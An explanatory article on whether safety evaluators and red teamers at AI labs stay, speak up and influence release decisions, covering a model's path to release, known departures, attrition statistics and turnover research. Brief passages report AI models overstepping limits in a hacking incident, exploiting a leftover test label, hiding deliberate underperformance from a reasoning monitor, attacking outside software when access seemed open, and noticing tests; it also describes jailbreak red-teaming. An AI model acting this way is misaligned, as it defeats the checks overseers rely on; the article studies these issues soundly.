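# Retention and influence of internal safety evaluators and red teams at AI labs

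## What do internal safety evaluators and red teams do?

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to look for dangers in those models before public release. An internal safety evaluator tests the company's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and reports the results. A red team attacks a model, or the safeguards around it, to find failures before others do. Their findings inform the release decision, which is the choice to deploy a model, delay it, restrict it or add safeguards first. Companies usually publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards.

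Much of what outsiders know about the risks of a new model starts with these employees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Evaluators are in an awkward position because they examine a product for the company that sells it, need that company's permission to see it, and leave decisions about the results to other people. How well the arrangement works depends on whether good evaluators stay, whether they speak up when something looks wrong, and whether anyone acts on what they say.

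### The people

Evaluators choose a danger to measure, write tasks that stand in for it, decide what score would be worrying, run the model and read what it did. Red teamers look for the worst case, so one attack that works is a success even if a thousand others failed. Some evaluators and red teamers are employees, and others work for contractors. Anthropic also engages crowd workers through data-work platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Contractors typically move on after handing over a finding, while employees can follow up and ask what happened to it.

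Alignment researchers try to make the model behave as its developers intend, so they change the behaviour that evaluators measure. In practice the two jobs overlap, because the people who study a behaviour are often the best placed to write a test for it. The overlap is a problem when the test is too similar to the training, because a good score is then weak evidence that the model behaves as intended.

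Evaluators may write the reports on their tests themselves, or colleagues from policy, legal or communications teams may write them. Companies write system cards in a corporate "we", so readers cannot tell whether the person who ran a test also wrote the description of it.

### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets the safeguards a model must have at each level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the process leading to the release in unusual detail.

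The first decision, made before the public launch, was whether OpenAI's own staff could use the model. Earlier OpenAI models had seriously overstepped their limits in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on hard problems from a hacking benchmark. OpenAI then introduced blocking alignment evaluations, which a new model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. A blocking test gives a finding about as much influence as it can have, because work stops by default and anyone who wants to resume must justify doing so. But it catches only behaviour that someone thought to test for.

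Small scoring choices can decide the result of a dangerous-capability test. Astra's safety training makes it refuse many questions about biology, so a raw score understates the model's knowledge. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI recorded a raw score of 63%, below its warning threshold of 80%. When the evaluators counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The company treated Astra as "High" risk in biology based on this and two other tests. It had less evidence to guide its judgment about the next level, Critical. It set provisional thresholds for three new tests with the help of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that setting them was difficult. Astra fell short on all three and on an older fourth test, mostly by a wide margin, so the exact thresholds probably did not matter this time. They could matter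 with a stronger model, because a threshold set slightly too high would cause the company to miss a finding even if nobody suppressed it.

Evaluators also have to check that a test measures what it is meant to. In one protein-binding task, interim versions of the model used a label that the test's designers had left in the software to work out how many correct answers to expect. The evaluators found this by reading transcripts, and the finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

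Standard cybersecurity benchmarks were too easy to measure much more of Astra's ability. It scored 100% on one of them at the lowest effort setting, and OpenAI suspected that it had partly memorized the historical flaws in that benchmark. Company experts therefore had Astra attack a real web browser in a laboratory, with a rule against giving it hints. It broke in after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, which was a good reason to discount the result. They had Astra try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

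In response to these findings, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened isolation and monitored all internal use in which the model could operate tools. Before launch, OpenAI also announced in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would at first get access for advanced cybersecurity work.

Other results are harder to act on. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range associated with a company threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are reasonable, but they leave the worrying score unresolved. Anthropic had already said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that one threshold decision was a much less clear judgement than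 for earlier models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major system card, calls Anthropic's threshold assessments "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), though he thinks they mostly lead to good decisions. If he is even partly right, the outcome depends heavily on who is in the discussion and how much weight their judgement carries.

A company can also publish its evaluators' finding in full and still release the model. Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by having a second model read the first one's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at keeping signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning. When evaluators told both models to fail a test deliberately and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than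 11% of the time. OpenAI published this and concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed on purpose. It released Astra anyway, arguing that other tests showed the model was more likely to respect restrictions. That argument has merit, but it relies on tests of good behaviour, and Astra often suspected it was being tested. The company added that it would not accept further decline beyond a limit, but gave no figure for the limit.

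OpenAI's internal red team tested Astra's safeguards with access to the model's reasoning and the confidential safeguard policies. One part of its automated attacks used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The attacks revealed new jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model past its own refusals, and the company added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which took into account how much forbidden help an attack unlocked and how far it damaged the model's abilities, so a weaker attack could work and still not meet them. Red-team findings like these seem to be among the easiest to use, because the fix is technical and need not delay a launch. When the successor model GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well, OpenAI adjusted what the model would refuse, according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz in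 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

The process ends with an internal report that the public does not see. OpenAI staff wrote a Safeguards Report, the company's Safety Advisory Group used it in making a recommendation, and the leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. Transcripts become scores, which are summarized in a paragraph that becomes part of the recommendation, and a caveat can be lost at any step. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to make clear that a model is not necessarily reliable just because no failures were observed. It also removed a comparison chart that it considered confusing, and later corrected health-test scores that had come from a faulty set-up. Only insiders would know whether an evaluator had asked for the stronger caveat before launch.

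### What outside evaluators cannot see

Outside evaluators are people or organisations that test a company's models or review its safety practices without being its employees. Outside testing has become common at the leading American companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, both tested Astra. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the institute, Frontier Design and METR examined Anthropic's November model before release.

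Outside evaluators find things that internal evaluators miss. In OpenAI's own test of whether Astra would attack computers outside its assigned task, the model never did. The UK institute ran a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, that fell to 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much the model behaved as it did because it suspected the situation wasn't real.

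The most obvious constraint on outside testers is time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. That reasoning mentioned that the task might be a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the effort setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The UK institute did not finish testing how well monitors could follow Astra through longer tasks. Outsiders may also receive a different model from the one released. Mowshowitz notes that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's model that was stronger at AI research than the released version.

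Even with more time, outsiders would normally see only the model, not the company's internal work. OpenAI keeps the full safeguards report internal, which is reasonable because attackers could use some of the details. Drafts, arguments over the recommendation, and tests that were proposed but never run also stay internal. An employee who notices that the published account is more favorable than the evidence supports may therefore know something that no outsider could work out.

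### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of how people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can exit, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns, or they can use voice, which means raising the problem with someone who could act on it. Voice takes more work than exit, and its results are less certain because they depend on other people.

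Exit and voice can strengthen each other. Managers have more reason to listen to someone who could plausibly leave and whose departure would hurt the organization. An employee with nowhere else to go has little of this leverage, and one who resigns at the first disappointment gives it up before using it. Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes people hesitate to leave even when leaving looks better, which gives voice time to work. Loyalty can also lead people to wait quietly for things to improve, which is one of several routes to silence.

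When dissatisfied people leave, an organization can also lose its strongest critics. Hirschman began with the puzzle of why the Nigerian railway served its customers badly and failed to improve even as it lost business to lorries. The shippers who cared most about good service would have complained loudest, but they were the first to switch. Public money covered the losses, so their departure did not alarm the managers either. Similarly, if the evaluators with the highest standards leave a safety team first, the remaining team may raise fewer objections, and its managers may mistake the silence for agreement.

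Evaluators who worry about the public, and not only about their jobs, cannot escape a dangerous model by resigning the way a customer escapes a bad product by changing brands. They still live in the world where the company releases it. Hirschman observed that such people may stay to prevent something worse, and may find it harder to leave as things deteriorate. He had in mind officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the Johnson administration. On his account, the administration gave these officials a recognised role as dissenters. They could speak freely, but everyone knew in advance what they would say, and by accepting the role they gave up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

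### Staying, speaking and influencing

Those officials stayed and spoke up, and the war went on. Retention, speaking up and influence are separate outcomes, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. Attrition, the share of a group that leaves within a stated period, can be low even in a team that has stopped objecting. An evaluator has influenced a decision only if it would have been different without their finding or objection, which is much harder to show than that somebody wrote a memo.

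Staying at a lab, raising concerns and influencing decisions can each happen without the other two. An evaluator who doubts that a test supports the claim in the system card might tell nobody, influence no decision, and stay until her shares vest. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time. By his own account, he had spoken up without getting the change he wanted. An engineer who never raises a concern might write a blocking test as a routine assignment and then take a job elsewhere. A year later, the test could still keep a model out of internal use.

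## How many of them leave?

No AI company publishes attrition figures for its safety teams, so outsiders have to rely on the names of people who left publicly, a former employee's estimate for one group at OpenAI, and statistics about whole companies.

### The known departures

The table below lists people who left a major lab between February 2024 and early October 2026 and either worked on safety or ethics or resigned in protest over them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* gives the fullest account of early 2024, and Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named more leavers that August. Fortune (2024) added John Schulman's move to Anthropic, and Fortune covered Miles Brundage's exit a month later. Steven Adler announced his departure on X in January 2025, and Wired reported Andrea Vallone's that November. The main sources for 2026 are Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*,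 Expansión (2026), Infobae and Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

Job titles in news reports are a poor guide to what people did. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* calls David Robinson the head of OpenAI's safety department. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson as saying he led the writing of the safety reports published with each major launch. The table therefore has "yes" under "Evaluator?" only where testing models was clearly a main part of the person's job.

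Superalignment was OpenAI's team for controlling future AI far more capable than people. OpenAI uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do most economically valuable work.

| Date | Person | Company and role | Evaluator? | How they left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | William Saunders | OpenAI, Superalignment researcher | No | Resigned | Transformer |
| Mar 2024 | Ryan Lowe | OpenAI, alignment researcher | No | Left | Transformer |
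| Apr 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI, Superalignment researchers | No | Reportedly fired | Transformer |
| Apr 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | No | Resigned | Transformer |
| Apr 2024 | Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI, policy researcher | No | Left | Transformer |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, chief scientist, co-led Superalignment | No | Resigned, founded a start-up | Fortune |
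| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI, co-led Superalignment | No | Resigned, joined Anthropic | Infobae |
| By Aug 2024 | Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov | OpenAI, AGI safety staff | Unclear | Left | Goldman |
| Aug 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI, co-founder | No | Moved to Anthropic | Fortune |
| Oct 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI, led AGI Readiness team | No | Resigned | Fortune |
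| Nov 2024 | Lilian Weng | OpenAI, vice-president of research and safety | Managed evaluators | Resigned, later co-founded a start-up | Her own post |
| Nov 2024 | Steven Adler | OpenAI, had led dangerous-capability testing | Yes | Resigned | His own post |
| End of 2025 | Andrea Vallone | OpenAI, led research on model policy | No | Resigned, joined Anthropic | Wired |
| Feb 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, researcher | No | Resigned | Scripps News |
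| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of Safeguards Research | Unclear | Resigned | Scripps News |
| Jul 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI, head of safety systems | Managed evaluators | Left | Expansión |
| Jul 2026 | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI, chief futurist, formerly led mission alignment | No | Resigned | Expansión |
| Aug 2026 | Chloé Bakalar | OpenAI, ethics lead | No | Left | Infobae |
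| Sep 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pre-training researcher | No | Resigned | Associated Press |
| Oct 2026 | Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni | OpenAI, safety researchers | Unclear | Fired | Kommersant |
| Oct 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI, led writing of system cards | Reported results | Resigned | Mowshowitz |

Very few of these people were internal safety evaluators. Adler is the only one whose job clearly included running tests for dangerous abilities, though Robinson described such tests for the public and Weng and Heidecke managed people who ran them. Most of the others researched how to control future systems or worked on policy. Coxon, whose resignation drew more attention than almost any other, worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. His departure is evidence of worry inside Anthropic, but not that the company has trouble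 keeping evaluators.

Twenty-eight of the thirty worked at OpenAI and two at Anthropic. No comparable public list of safety leavers exists for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, names more than a dozen prominent people who left DeepMind, but they are known for building models or for scientific research. The lack of names could mean that safety staff at these companies stay, that they leave quietly, or that reporters have fewer contacts there.

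Safety staff at OpenAI left during a period of wider turnover. Infobae cites an August 2026 count of at least 14 senior people who had left their posts or reduced their roles that year, including the heads of revenue and marketing.

### From about 30 to about 16

A list of people who left doesn't show what share of the staff they made up. The best-known estimate comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. He described people "individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout.

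Both numbers are the recollection of one former employee, who had left four months before he gave them. They cover people working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. Goldman points out that OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its current models, which is where much day-to-day testing happens. So even if the estimate is right, it may be little help in working out how many evaluators left.

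Later articles cited the number without these limits. By October, Fortune was reporting that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, without mentioning AGI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* changed Goldman's "nearly half" to more than half.

### Is 14 out of 30 unusual?

The loss of 14 people is meaningful only in comparison with ordinary attrition at technology companies. The most useful benchmark comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies and uses its employment data to help them recruit. Of the people hired at least two years earlier, 80% at Anthropic were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

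SignalFire took these figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which people may be slow to update. It left out xAI and DeepSeek as too new, and the Meta figure covers the whole company because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic group consisted of people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warned that this made retention at OpenAI and Anthropic hard to judge.

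Newer data do not replace these figures. SignalFire (2026) gives no retention rate for any AI lab. It reports attrition of about 9% among engineers at 12 large technology companies, but does not state the period. Nolan reports how many people each lab hires for every one who leaves, using figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks research and engineering staff. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

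These ratios are not attrition rates, because a fast-growing company can have a high ratio while losing many people. Dividing the yearly growth rate by one less than the ratio gives a rough estimate of yearly departures as a share of starting staff. Zeki puts annual growth at 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic, which gives about 21 departures a year per 100 starting staff at OpenAI and 7 at Anthropic. The growth figures are averages over several years, so this is only a plausibility check, but the OpenAI result is close to the 18% a year implied by SignalFire's two-year retention figure of 67%.

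Suppose, then, that each of the 30 people had the same chance *p* of leaving as any other OpenAI employee, and that they decided independently. The number of leavers follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of losing at least 14 is

P(X ≥ 14) = Σ C(30, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to k = 30,

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 30. If people leave at a steady rate, the chance of leaving within *t* years is p = 1 − 0.67^(t/2).

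The answer depends heavily on *t*, the period over which people left, and on who counts as having left. Kokotajlo spoke of an exodus during 2024, which suggests about eight months, but he gave no exact date for the starting figure of 30. Goldman notes that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams. If four of the 14 people counted as having left had only changed teams, the company would have lost 10.

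| Period | Chance that one person leaves | Expected leavers out of 30 | Chance of 14 or more | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 12.5% | 3.7 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 12 months | 18.1% | 5.4 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 29 |
| 24 months | 33% | 9.9 | 1 in 12 | 55% |

Ordinary attrition is a very poor explanation for 14 departures in eight months or a year. Over two years, we should expect it to cause 10 departures, and 14 would be bad luck. The two-year figure is even weaker evidence of an unusual cause because people noticed this group after it had shrunk. If a company had 20 teams of 30 people, each with a 1 in 12 chance of a loss this large, at least one team would probably have one by luck alone.

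Defining the group differently can also make the losses look worse. Transformer looked at the people credited on OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of grants for superalignment research, excluding administrative and communications staff, and found that only three of the ten were still at OpenAI in May 2024. That is a 70% loss in five months, but the group is so small that each person accounts for ten percentage points.

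The assumption that people leave independently is probably wrong too. Colleagues follow a respected manager out, or a rival recruits several at once, and either makes a large loss more likely than the formula implies. So if Kokotajlo's numbers are roughly right, I think the calculation shows that something beyond ordinary turnover happened to this group in 2024, but it cannot identify the cause.

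### What the counts miss

Public lists of departures contain too many protesters and senior people, and too few ordinary testers and contractors. People who resign with an essay in a national newspaper get noticed, but those who just update their LinkedIn profile and start another job usually don't, although Transformer did learn of O'Keefe's exit from such a profile. An evaluator who left because the work had become pointless, and told nobody, would not appear on any list.

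Reorganisations also make retention harder to measure. OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team in October 2024 and distributed its staff among other teams, Fortune reported. In July 2026, as Heidecke left, the company placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice-president in charge of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. An evaluator who moves to product work in a reorganisation still counts as retained, although the testing team has lost her. A disbanded team may also look like a mass departure when its members are doing the same work under a new manager.

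Growth also makes departures harder to measure. OpenAI added nearly 1,000 employees in the year after November 2023, reaching 1,700, according to Obsolete. At that pace, experienced people become a small minority even if none of them leave. Robinson wrote in October 2026 that three and a half years had made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

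Some exits are also reversible. Weng left OpenAI and co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines, but Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relays a report that she was going back to OpenAI to work on AI that helps to improve AI. A count of departures would include her exit in 2024 but miss her return, and a count of safety staff should not add her back, given her reported role. Leike and Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic, so Anthropic gained two of the people OpenAI lost.

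### When departures damage a team

Even a perfect count of departures would not measure how much worse a team had become at its job. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) pooled 110 independent samples across many industries and found a correlation of about −0.15, meaning that organisations with higher turnover tended to perform slightly worse. Some of that correlation may arise because people leave organisations that are already failing. The correlation was close to zero for firings of individual employees, perhaps because managers mostly fire weak performers. That is little reassurance when a company fires a safety researcher over an alleged leak, because the allegation is unrelated to how good the person was at the work.

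An average also doesn't show who left. In *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?*, Hausknecht and Holwerda (2013) argue that a turnover rate counts very different losses as equal. They say the damage depends on how skilled the leavers were compared with the remaining staff and the newcomers, whether the departures were close together in time, and whether they were concentrated in the same positions. Superalignment lost both its leaders in the same week of May 2024. Losing two junior researchers a year apart would have meant the same number of departures but probably far less disruption.

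In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, Ton and Huckman (2008) followed the stores of an American retail chain for 48 months. Higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service, but mainly in stores whose managers did not insist on standard procedures. Where managers did, rising turnover had no negative effect on performance.

Shops differ greatly from AI labs, and nobody has published a similar study of safety teams. If the finding carries over, it would apply to some parts of evaluators' work more than others. A new employee can rerun a documented benchmark and get the same score as the person who wrote it. It is harder to teach someone to read transcripts closely enough to catch a model exploiting a leftover label, as OpenAI's evaluators caught Astra doing. A team that lost its most experienced people could still deliver every result on time,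 and its managers might not notice the lost skill until a test misled them.

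## Why do they stay or go?

Since the 1950s, organisational psychologists have studied why people quit their jobs. Nobody has published a test of their models on evaluators at AI labs, but several safety researchers have publicly explained why they left, and their statements can be compared with the models' predictions.

### Three accounts of quitting

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon proposed that people leave a job when they both want to and can. They want to leave mainly because they are dissatisfied with the job, and how easily they can leave depends on how many other jobs they think they could get. Carsten and Spector (1987), in *Unemployment, Job Satisfaction, and Employee Turnover*, found that dissatisfaction is more strongly correlated with quitting when unemployment is low. Safety researchers at AI labs have had plenty of other job options, so dissatisfaction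 should lead more of them to quit than in most occupations.

Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell argued in *An Alternative Approach* (1994) that many people who quit were not especially unhappy beforehand. Their model usually starts with a shock, an event that makes someone think about leaving, such as a merger or an unexpected job offer. Some people already have a plan to leave, and the event prompts them to act on it. Others leave without looking for another job because the event clashes with their values or goals. A third group compares their current job with an offer and takes the better one. The model also includes the older explanation, in which dissatisfaction builds up without a shock until the person quits.

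In *Why People Stay*, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) used the term job embeddedness for what keeps people in a job. They divided it into people's links to others, their fit with the job and the community, and what they would give up by leaving. Among grocery and hospital workers, embeddedness helped predict who would quit even after the researchers accounted for job satisfaction and other job options.

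All these predictors are fairly weak. *A Meta-Analysis of Antecedents and Correlates of Employee Turnover* (Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner, 2000) pooled decades of studies and found that leaving correlated at about −0.2 with job satisfaction and only about −0.1 with pay. The best predictor was a stated intention to quit, at about 0.4, which helps forecast departures but doesn't explain why people intend to quit. *Surveying the Forest* (Rubenstein and colleagues, 2018) found somewhat stronger correlations, near −0.3 for satisfaction and about the same for embeddedness.

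SignalFire's data imply that OpenAI loses roughly 18% of its staff in a year. If a company with that rate were split into a more satisfied half and a less satisfied half, a correlation of −0.2 between satisfaction and leaving would mean that about 26% of the less satisfied half leave within the year, compared with about 10% of the other half. The less satisfied people would be more than twice as likely to leave, but about three quarters of them would still be there a year later.

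### Four resignations

Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 seems to have come from slowly growing dissatisfaction. He had long disagreed with the leadership on practical as well as moral grounds. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. He also thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and other preparation for the next models. OpenAI had promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune later reported that the team never got it.

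Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model and that they would delay releases if necessary. Their reply addressed the charge of haste more than the complaint about compute. Leike also described a strong reason to stay. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*, he called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because the problem he worked on was so urgent. He then joined Anthropic, where he could keep working on it.

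Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI in February 2026 had a clearer trigger, the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote that the week's events had confirmed a "slow realization", as quoted in Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. A shock and a long build-up can evidently work together. She argued that people confide their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs to chatbots, and that advertising based on those confidences could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. Alex Turner's exit also had an obvious trigger. He left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*.

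OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Hitzig expected the company to weaken those pledges once it depended on the revenue. Repeating the pledges therefore does not answer her objection. Altman's best-known defence of the advertisements that month was a reply to a mocking Anthropic commercial, not to her. She had some grounds for doubt, since he had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024.

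David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. In an interview published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots but was not nearly careful enough for agents that act in the world. He wanted redundancy like that of commercial aviation, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash.

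The shock was probably the summer's security incidents, especially the one at Hugging Face. Robinson did not leave at once. In September he posted that things at OpenAI were changing daily but that he did not know whether they were changing fast enough, as Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reports. He later explained that he could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but that current projects left him and his colleagues little time for anything larger. He concluded that companies also needed outside pressure, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*.

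OpenAI answered that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when needed. It also pointed to more work with external evaluators and better real-time monitoring, Mint reported. There is some evidence for both sides. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents. She also reported that on 28 August, well before Robinson left, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

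Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is the hardest to fit to any model of why people leave. He led the company's safeguards research and wrote that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. But he wrote that he was proud of his work and had achieved what he hoped to, and he planned to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving.

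In the most critical line of his letter, he described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) presents this as a remark about the safety team, while Tech Brew describes it as something he felt himself. Neither Semafor nor Global News included a reply from Anthropic to the letter. The letter may be a tactful complaint about the company or a farewell from someone who had finished one thing and wanted to do another, so it is weak evidence about how Anthropic treats its safety staff.

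### Does one exit cause another?

In *Turnover Contagion* (2009), Felps and colleagues studied 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a national hospitality company. People were more likely to quit when their co-workers were weakly embedded in their jobs and were looking for other work, even after the researchers controlled for other individual and group factors. This may be because colleagues who talk about interviews and offers make leaving seem normal and achievable.

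OpenAI's losses in 2024 look like a case of departures prompting more departures, but they could also have had a shared cause. Fortune listed eight people who left after Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The company had also disbanded the team the two men led, and people who had worked on the same problems probably had some of the same complaints, so they could have left without influencing one another. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing who was already looking for a job before the leaders left, and nobody has published that.

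The apparent order of departures can also be misleading. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* suggests that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 led others to follow him, naming Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, and Joe Benton of Anthropic. But Benton had left the safety team more than a week before Coxon's announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more, and sooner. A public exit may thus encourage other leavers to speak, which would make steady departures look like a sudden increase.

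### Launch schedules and harmful material

Interview studies include staff who never wrote a public resignation letter. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2021) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI, the effort to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. Their employers often acted only after bad publicity or pressure from regulators. Individuals did much of the work on top of their normal duties, and often got little credit for it under their companies' performance measures.

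Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 technology workers involved in AI ethics for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and found similar problems. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and to express their results in the metrics that managers rewarded. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising an ethical problem was therefore a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

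Robinson's account of a team too busy with the next launch to change anything is very similar to this, and OpenAI's safety staff have been reorganised several times. Still, the people in both studies mostly did different work from today's evaluators, whose tests are a formal part of release decisions. Neither study tracked who quit over time, so the findings describe reasons to be unhappy, which are only loosely related to leaving.

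The work itself can be distressing, which gives red teamers another reason to leave. To test whether a model will help a child abuser, a red teamer may have to write convincingly as one, read the answer and keep trying until something works. Unlike content moderators, who look at material other people made, red teamers help to make terrible material, and they have done their job well when they succeed.

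Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that employers should treat this strain as a workplace safety issue. They compare red teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, and suggest borrowing those professions' protective practices, such as actors' routines for stepping out of a role. Their case rests on these comparisons and doesn't establish how many red teamers suffer harm or how many leave because of it. None of the four leavers discussed above gave this kind of strain as a reason, but none was mainly a red teamer. Testers who work mainly on hacking or laboratory protocols probably face less of it than those who test for abuse and violence.

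### Shares and other offers

The weak correlation between pay and quitting was measured mostly in ordinary jobs, where a rise or a bonus rarely changes anyone's life, but shares in an AI lab can. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, and Nolan reported in September that it was aiming to list in mid-October at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly hoping to list at more than $1 trillion, probably in 2027.

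Employees usually receive shares gradually over several years and lose any unvested shares if they leave. Suppose an evaluator joins with a grant worth $1 million that vests evenly over four years. After two years, half of it is unvested. If the company's value has risen tenfold, leaving would cost her $5 million, compared with $500,000 at the original price. Once the company goes public and she can sell her vested shares, she has less reason to stay because she no longer needs the salary. A burst of departures soon after a listing would therefore be poor evidence that something had gone wrong with safety.

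Shares may also affect what people say while they stay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he worried that equity could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt the company commercially, and planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value. But owning shares can also help an employee in an internal argument, because she can tell colleagues that the safer choice would cost her money too. Until 2024, OpenAI also made departing employees' vested equity depend on a promise not to criticise it.

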